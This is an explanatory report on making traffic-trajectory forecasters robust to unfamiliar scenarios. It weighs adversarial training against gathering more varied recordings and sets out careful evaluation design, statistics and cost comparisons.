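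A forecaster with limited capacity can lose accuracy on familiar data as it gains accuracy on unfamiliar data. The one-parameter forecaster must use the same w for every sensor. Trained on equal amounts of data from both sensors, it has errors of 0.281 on the familiar sensor and 0.473 on the noisier one. A forecaster that could identify the sensor would avoid this tradeoff by using w = 0.818 for the familiar sensor and 0.6 for the noisier one, with errors of 0.264 and 0.460. This difference in capacity may partly explain why Feng and colleagues' largest forecaster gained more from pooled datasets than the smallest did.

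Adversarial training can also strain a forecaster's capacity, because the model has to fit the original scenarios and stay accurate around each of them. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) summarise theoretical results in which a network needs more parameters to respond less sharply to its inputs.

### Robustness against ordinary accuracy

In the sensor example, adversarial training raises the error on familiar scenarios from 0.264 to 0.279 even with unlimited data. Researchers disagree about how often such a loss is unavoidable. For linear regression, *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Javanmard and colleagues (2020) with working out the trade-off precisely and setting limits that apply to any algorithm.

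Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that a loss of ordinary accuracy can also come simply from too little data. In their setting, adding altered examples can raise the ordinary error even though every altered example has the correct outcome and some rule is both accurate and robust.

Suppose a forecaster has three inputs, and the correct weights for the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example involves the third input alone. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so the first two weights are set to 0. A second example is then added in which the first two inputs both equal 1 and the outcome is, correctly, 1. The smallest weights that fit are now 0.5 and 0.5, which moves the first weight closer to its correct value but the second further away. If the first input has a variance of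 1 and the second a variance of 4, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25.

The arithmetic is the same wherever the extra example came from, so a single recording could cause the same harm. The harm disappears once the examples cover every direction in the input space. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar trend in neural networks that classify small photographs. Adversarial training reduced the networks' ordinary accuracy less as the training set grew.

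They also tested a remedy called robust self-training, in which a normally trained network labels many extra images and a second network trains adversarially on both these and the original images. They prove that this method never raises the ordinary error in linear regression without noise in the outcomes. The table gives their results on photographs, with 500,000 extra images in the last row.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
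|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and also improved robustness. In forecasting, a team wouldn't need a network to label most new recordings, because each recording already shows what happened next. The result therefore suggests adding recordings to adversarial training rather than choosing one or the other, although it comes from images and includes no test on naturally occurring out-of-distribution data.

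Some alterations did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. When the adversary could only rotate and shift the photographs, training on the worst of ten random choices gave 95.0% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 94.6% without alterations and 95.1% with a single random choice. Choosing the worst raised accuracy under attack from 67.7% to 73.9%. It therefore helped against the same kind of attack but made almost no difference on ordinary images.

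Theory from 2026 has not settled whether enough data always removes the trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in all but the simplest version of its setting, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) discusses Nakkiran's different explanation, that accuracy falls because the available models are too simple. It also gives accuracy guarantees for adversarial training on limited data. The two results don't contradict each other because they concern different classification problems and measures of accuracy. For a forecaster, the explanations differ in whether a larger network or more recordings could recover the lost accuracy. In the sensor example neither could,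 because a single noisy reading always leaves some doubt about the state.

### How much data robust training needs

Robust training can require more data than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for the simple problem of deciding which of two overlapping clouds of points a new point belongs to, where each point has d coordinates. They choose the overlap so that one training example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. If an adversary can move every coordinate by a fixed small amount, reliable classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, whatever the training method.

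This is because a small sample leaves a small error in the estimated weight of every coordinate. These errors largely cancel on ordinary points, but an adversary can make them add up. For the lane-change forecaster's 160 inputs, √d is about 13, but this is only a rough guide because the proof doesn't specify the constants and is about classification.

The theorem is about attacks, but its proof uses a single change for each class, regardless of the classifier. The same limit therefore applies to some fixed shifts that aren't tailored to the model. But it applies to the worst such shift, and a typical change of city or sensor may be far milder.

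Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern with more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did. A team that stops collecting data when its ordinary test score levels off may therefore stop too early for adversarial training. The amount of data needed also depends on its structure. When images are nearly black and white, rounding each pixel to black or white removes most small attacks, so far fewer examples are enough.

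More data can hurt adversarially trained models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies how these models perform on test data as the training set grows. With a weak adversary, more data always helps. With a medium one, it may help, then hurt, then help again. With a strong one, more data hurts, possibly after a brief improvement. A team that tries adversarial training at one dataset size could therefore draw a conclusion that doesn't hold at another.

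For predicting a number, as forecasters do, Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show how data and attack size combine. Suppose the true rule has no sudden jumps and depends on d inputs, and an adversary can move the inputs by a distance r. Leaving out constants, the lowest squared error that a method can guarantee is

r² + n^(−2/(2 + d))

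Only the second term falls as the number of examples n grows. With one input and r = 0.1, the two terms are equal at 1,000 examples, and more data helps much less after that. With more inputs, the second term falls more slowly.

Models that fit every training example exactly do worse, and they can become less robust as data are added. Such a model reproduces the random part of each recorded outcome, so an adversary can move a new input onto whichever nearby training example has the most extreme outcome. More data put more examples within reach. The largest random deviation is typically about 1.8 standard deviations among 10 examples and about 2.7 among 100. Peng and Yang call this effect the curse of sample size. It affects error under attack, but on ordinary inputs the best exactly fitting methods improve with more data as fast as any others. Adding recordings could therefore make a forecaster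 that memorised its recorded futures better on familiar scenarios and worse on adversarial ones, even if the traffic stayed the same.

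## How can a team test the two options fairly?

The lane-change study compared four training sets at a single dataset size and used one natural OOD test per experiment. A fuller comparison needs two more training sets, several dataset sizes and more than one kind of OOD test.

### Six training sets

Suppose a team starts with N recorded scenarios. It trains one forecaster on these alone and five others on the same N plus N more, using a different kind of additional scenario for each of the five.

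| Added to the N original scenarios | What this version helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The starting point |
| Recordings from the same source | The effect of size alone |
| Recordings from other places, sensors or conditions | The effect of variety, at equal size |
| Randomly altered copies | The effect of altering scenarios without targeting |
| Adversarial scenarios | The effect of targeting the alterations |
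| Half new recordings, half adversarial scenarios | Whether the two work better together |

It is easy to compare training sets of different sizes by mistake. When Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison with 30,000 trajectories from each of three datasets, their pooled set seems to have contained all 90,000. AutoBot's error on nuScenes was 3.38 after training on nuScenes alone and 3.25 after training on the pool. Either the added variety or the tripled size could explain the difference. A pool of 10,000 trajectories from each dataset would have isolated the effect of variety.

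The team should also train each forecaster for the same number of parameter updates, rather than the same number of passes, because ten passes through 2N scenarios give twice as many updates as ten passes through N. An adversary that starts a new search each round produces many versions of its N scenarios during training, so the team should redraw the random copies just as often. The random changes should also be about as large as the adversary's and of the same kinds, which was not the case in Agarwal and Chinchali's camera experiments.

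The team should then repeat the comparison at several values of N. Suppose the error on unfamiliar scenarios is 1.5 + 40/√N metres with added recordings and 1.7 + 20/√N metres with adversarial scenarios. The adversarial version is better at N = 2,500 (2.1 metres against 2.3) but worse at N = 40,000 (1.8 against 1.7). The two errors are equal at N = 10,000, and a team that tested only one size would not know whether it was above or below that point. With a different distribution shift, the adversarial version might level off at a lower error and never fall behind.

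With six training sets, four sizes and five random seeds, the team would train 120 networks, or 2,400 if it tries 20 settings for each. That is practical for a small forecaster. For a large one, the team could try fewer settings, but it should try the same number for every version.

### Choosing settings without looking at the test

The team has to choose a learning rate and a stopping point for each version, and also a limit or penalty on the attack for the adversarial versions. The data used to make these choices can change which method performs better.

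Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, demonstrated this with DomainBed, a set of tests for image classifiers. Each of its seven collections contains images from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained each classifier on all but one source and tested it on the one left out. They gave each of nine training methods 20 random settings per test and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table compares average accuracy (%) for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that relate to the answer in the same way in every training source.

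| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training source in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Held-out images from the test source | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM leads only when the researchers choose settings using images from the test source. Its lead is small and comes entirely from one collection of coloured digits, where the relation between image and label differs between sources. On that collection, choosing settings with images from the test source instead of the training sources raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2% and ordinary training's from 52.0% to 58.5%. Without that collection, ordinary training would lead by 70.7% to 69.0%, even with settings chosen on the test source.

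Ordinary training also beat all previously published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz more cautiously suspected that their larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning had helped, and noted that other methods might improve with the same changes. In a forecasting comparison, a baseline trained with less care could likewise make either option look good.

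The adversary's strength is hard to choose because familiar data tend to favour a weak adversary, as in the sensor example, and choosing on the final test would leak test information into the model. A reasonable compromise is to set aside one unfamiliar source, such as a particular town, and use it to choose settings for all six versions. The final tests must then use other sources. Because the town's recordings give the team some information about unfamiliar conditions, the comparison should include their cost.

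This town has to supply plenty of scenarios. In a setting where the rarest groups had only two validation examples each, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a long search can find a model that gets both right by luck. A model with an even chance on each example gets both right a quarter of the time, so about ten out of 40 such models would have a perfect score.

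The final tests should cover shifts in different directions, since a method can help with one and hurt with another. For driving, a good set might include a new city, a noisier sensor, a cleaner sensor, faster traffic and drivers who slow down but then refuse to give way. The team should report results on adversarial scenarios separately.

A team should not use its final test data to tune the adversary or train its scenario generator, the way night images were used in the runway experiment. Test data can also leak in through pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed for not addressing what pretrained weights may already contain. A team that starts from a pretrained forecaster should check whether the pretraining data included its test series.

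### An example with sensor faults

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these precautions. The forecasting models receive 96 hours of readings on air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer or motorway traffic. The test simulates eight sensor faults one at a time, including drift, noise, stuck sensors and missing readings. The faults alter only these input readings, not the recorded future values.

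The test faults were based on documented sensor failures rather than chosen to do the most damage to a given forecaster. Seven other fault types were defined for training only, so that teams could train on faults without using the ones in the test. Every model's settings were chosen on clean validation data, with up to 40 candidates per configuration. This strict rule avoids leakage, but it may select a weaker adversary than the one that would best prepare a model for the faults.

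The study reports the error on clean data, the error under the worst fault, and the ratio of the two, called degradation. For the air-quality and wind-turbine data, noise was usually the most damaging fault. Adversarial training with PGD and training on random perturbations reduced degradation most for these two datasets, so random perturbations were again a serious alternative to targeted ones. For the traffic data, missing or stuck readings did the most damage. PGD increased degradation there, and training on the separate fault types reduced it. The PGD results for all three datasets held across three training runs, but the benefit of training on faults did not hold consistently for the air-quality or wind-turbine data.

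On the traffic data, PGD reduced the forecasting error but increased degradation, the ratio of the error under a fault to the clean error. For example, if the clean error falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and the error under a fault falls from 0.90 to 0.86, the ratio rises from 1.50 to 1.56 because the clean error has fallen proportionally more. A team that looked only at the ratio would reject the model with lower error in both conditions.

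The benchmark doesn't include versions trained on more recordings, so it can't compare the two options unless a team adds them. Windmann and colleagues also caution that when a model's performance drops little under simulated faults, this is evidence of robustness only to those faults. They recommend checking the model against faults recorded from the system in question.

### When familiar scores predict unfamiliar ones

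A forecasting model may do better on unfamiliar scenarios only because it has become better at forecasting in general. To see whether a method gives an extra benefit on unfamiliar scenarios, a team needs to know how scores on those scenarios usually change as scores on familiar ones improve.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data. On axes stretched near 0% and 100%, the points for many natural shifts lay close to a straight line. For one pair of small-photograph datasets, the line explained 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 80% of the original set moved models along the line but not off it. On such a shift, adding data from the same source improves accuracy on unfamiliar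 data by a predictable amount.

The line is much less reliable for some other shifts. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar tissue images, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The line explained only 44% of the variation after independent noise was added to every pixel, compared with 93% when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images themselves. Independent noise resembles a simple sensor fault, so a forecasting team that expects noisier sensors should be wary of relying on familiar scores. In Miller and colleagues' theory, the line can also fail when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift.

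Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use the line as a baseline. They define effective robustness as

unfamiliar accuracy − the unfamiliar accuracy that the line predicts from familiar accuracy

A forecasting team could do the same with errors, subtracting the actual error from the predicted one so that a positive number is still good. Suppose forecasters trained on different amounts of original data have errors twice as large on unfamiliar scenarios as on familiar ones. The starting forecaster has a familiar error of 1.0 metres and an unfamiliar error of 2.0. Added data reduce these to 0.8 and 1.6, while adversarial training changes them to 1.1 and 1.9. Doubling the adversarial version's familiar error gives a predicted unfamiliar error of 2.2 metres, so its effective robustness is 0.3 metres. The version with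 added data has an effective robustness of zero, yet its unfamiliar error fell by 0.4 metres, compared with only 0.1 for the adversarial version. Taori and colleagues call this reduction in unfamiliar error relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should increase both effective and relative robustness.

In an evaluation of 204 image classifiers, some of the adversarially trained ones show why a team should look at both effective robustness and plain accuracy. In one type of test, a classifier had to recognise an object in the worst of several neighbouring video frames. On two video collections, adversarially trained classifiers scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points above what their accuracy on familiar images predicted, which is their effective robustness. But in comparisons within one network design, their accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 and 0.7 points lower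 than without adversarial training. They had also started with lower accuracy on familiar images.

Taori and colleagues conclude that only training on larger and more diverse datasets improved robustness on several natural shifts. On new collections of images, the best of these classifiers showed only about 1 to 2 points of effective robustness, and one trained on 300 million images showed none. In the worst-frame tests, one classifier trained on extra data reached 2.4 and 7.4 points of effective robustness while keeping high accuracy. This is broad evidence in favour of varied data. However, the classifiers date from 2020 or earlier and came from many research groups, so their training sets were not matched as they would be in the six-version experiment.

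Training on varied data also makes robustness harder to measure. A forecaster trained partly on another city may do worse on the original one. The line then predicts worse performance on unfamiliar scenarios, which makes the forecaster look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in image classifiers. Classifiers trained on the larger ImageNet collection had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on a new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, when the prediction used familiar accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone. The figure fell to 0.6 when the prediction used familiar tests for both training sources. A team should therefore hold out familiar scenarios from every source it trains on. Fitting the prediction then takes more models, including some trained on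 mixtures of the sources.

Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data can move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks on the same kind of tissue images, for one to ten passes through the training data. In nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar images and lowered it on unfamiliar ones. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together after a fixed number of passes. They found similar conflicts, to different degrees, on four of five other datasets. A team that keeps only the checkpoint with the best familiar score would miss this, so it should save checkpoints throughout training and compare them on the town set aside for choosing settings.

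Noise in the training data is one possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation. Recorded tracks often contain errors and irrelevant road users, so this could happen in driving too, though the paper's proof is for a linear classifier.

The choice of tests can also hide a conflict between performance on familiar and unfamiliar scenarios. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a good straight-line relationship between the two may come from averaging over unfamiliar examples, even though some groups of them don't follow it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests leave out the shifts in which a misleading shortcut fails. A forecaster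 that treats slowing as a sign of giving way should therefore be tested on the drivers who slow down but refuse to give way, with a separate score for those scenarios.

### Counting independent scenarios

To compare two forecasters, a team can subtract one's error from the other's on each test scenario and average the differences. Suppose the standard deviation of these differences is twice their mean. With 100 independent scenarios, the standard error is 2/√100 = 0.2 times the mean. The mean is then 5 standard errors above zero, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

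If the 100 scenarios come from 19 drivers and each driver's scenarios are nearly identical, the test contains only about 19 independent results. The standard error is then 2/√19 = 0.46 times the mean, so the mean is about 2.2 standard errors above zero. With so few drivers, the usual 5% threshold is about 2.1 standard errors, so the result barely passes. The lane-change recordings came from 19 pairs of volunteers, but nobody has reported how similar each pair's trials were.

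Most cases lie between these extremes. If each driver supplies k scenarios and the gains on any two of them have correlation r, then n scenarios are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the 100 scenarios are worth about 32, and the mean is 2.8 standard errors above zero. Recording 10,000 scenarios from the same 19 drivers would raise this only to 3.1. Recording one scenario from each of 100 drivers would raise it to 5.

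The simplest remedy is to average the gain for each driver and calculate the standard error from those averages. No driver should appear in both the training and the test set. If the claim is about new cities, the team should count cities rather than scenarios, because thousands of scenarios from two cities are only two examples of a new city. The gain can also vary with the random seed used in training, and more test data can't reveal that variation, so the team should also report how much the gain changes between training runs.

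Near-duplicates can also make the relation between familiar and unfamiliar scores look erratic. Miller and colleagues replaced a varied set of small photographs with many altered copies of a few. Unfamiliar scores varied much more between models when they did this to the test set than when they did it to the training set.

### Decisions and costs

The forecaster with the lowest average error may not lead to the safest driving. Suppose forecaster A misses by 1 metre in each of 100 scenarios, while forecaster B misses by 0.5 metres in 98 of them and by 10 metres in the other two, where another car cuts in. B has the lower average error, 0.69 metres, but if any miss above 3 metres leads to a crash, B causes two crashes and A causes none.

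A team that will use its forecasts for driving should therefore measure how good the resulting decisions are as well as the forecasting error. It should choose the controller before seeing any results, and use the same controller and training loss for every version. The decision results apply only to the controller tested, since a more cautious one might avoid both crashes, so it is worth still reporting forecasting error, which other teams can compare with their own. Windmann and colleagues measured only forecasting error, so their results do not show which sensor faults would lead to bad decisions.

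Recorded and generated scenarios rarely cost the same. Suppose recording and cleaning one ordinary scenario costs $1, and one in 500 contains a near-crash. Each recorded near-crash then costs $500. The cost of a generated scenario has to include failed attempts. Fewer than a quarter of STRIVE's searches produced a crash that the planner could have avoided. Suppose each usable generated scenario costs $5, including failed attempts and a human check of its future, and building the generator costs $20,000. A budget of $50,000 would buy 100 recorded near-crashes or 6,000 generated ones. The recordings would also include 49,900 ordinary scenarios, and all the recorded futures would be real.

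A team pays for training each time it retrains the forecaster. If an ordinary training run costs $2,000 and an adversarial one costs three times as much, a team that retrains every month pays an extra $48,000 a year, nearly as much as the whole data budget. Adversarial scenarios may also need regenerating when the forecaster changes, while recordings remain useful. The team should run the comparison again with equal total budgets, including the cost of retraining over the period it expects to use the forecaster.
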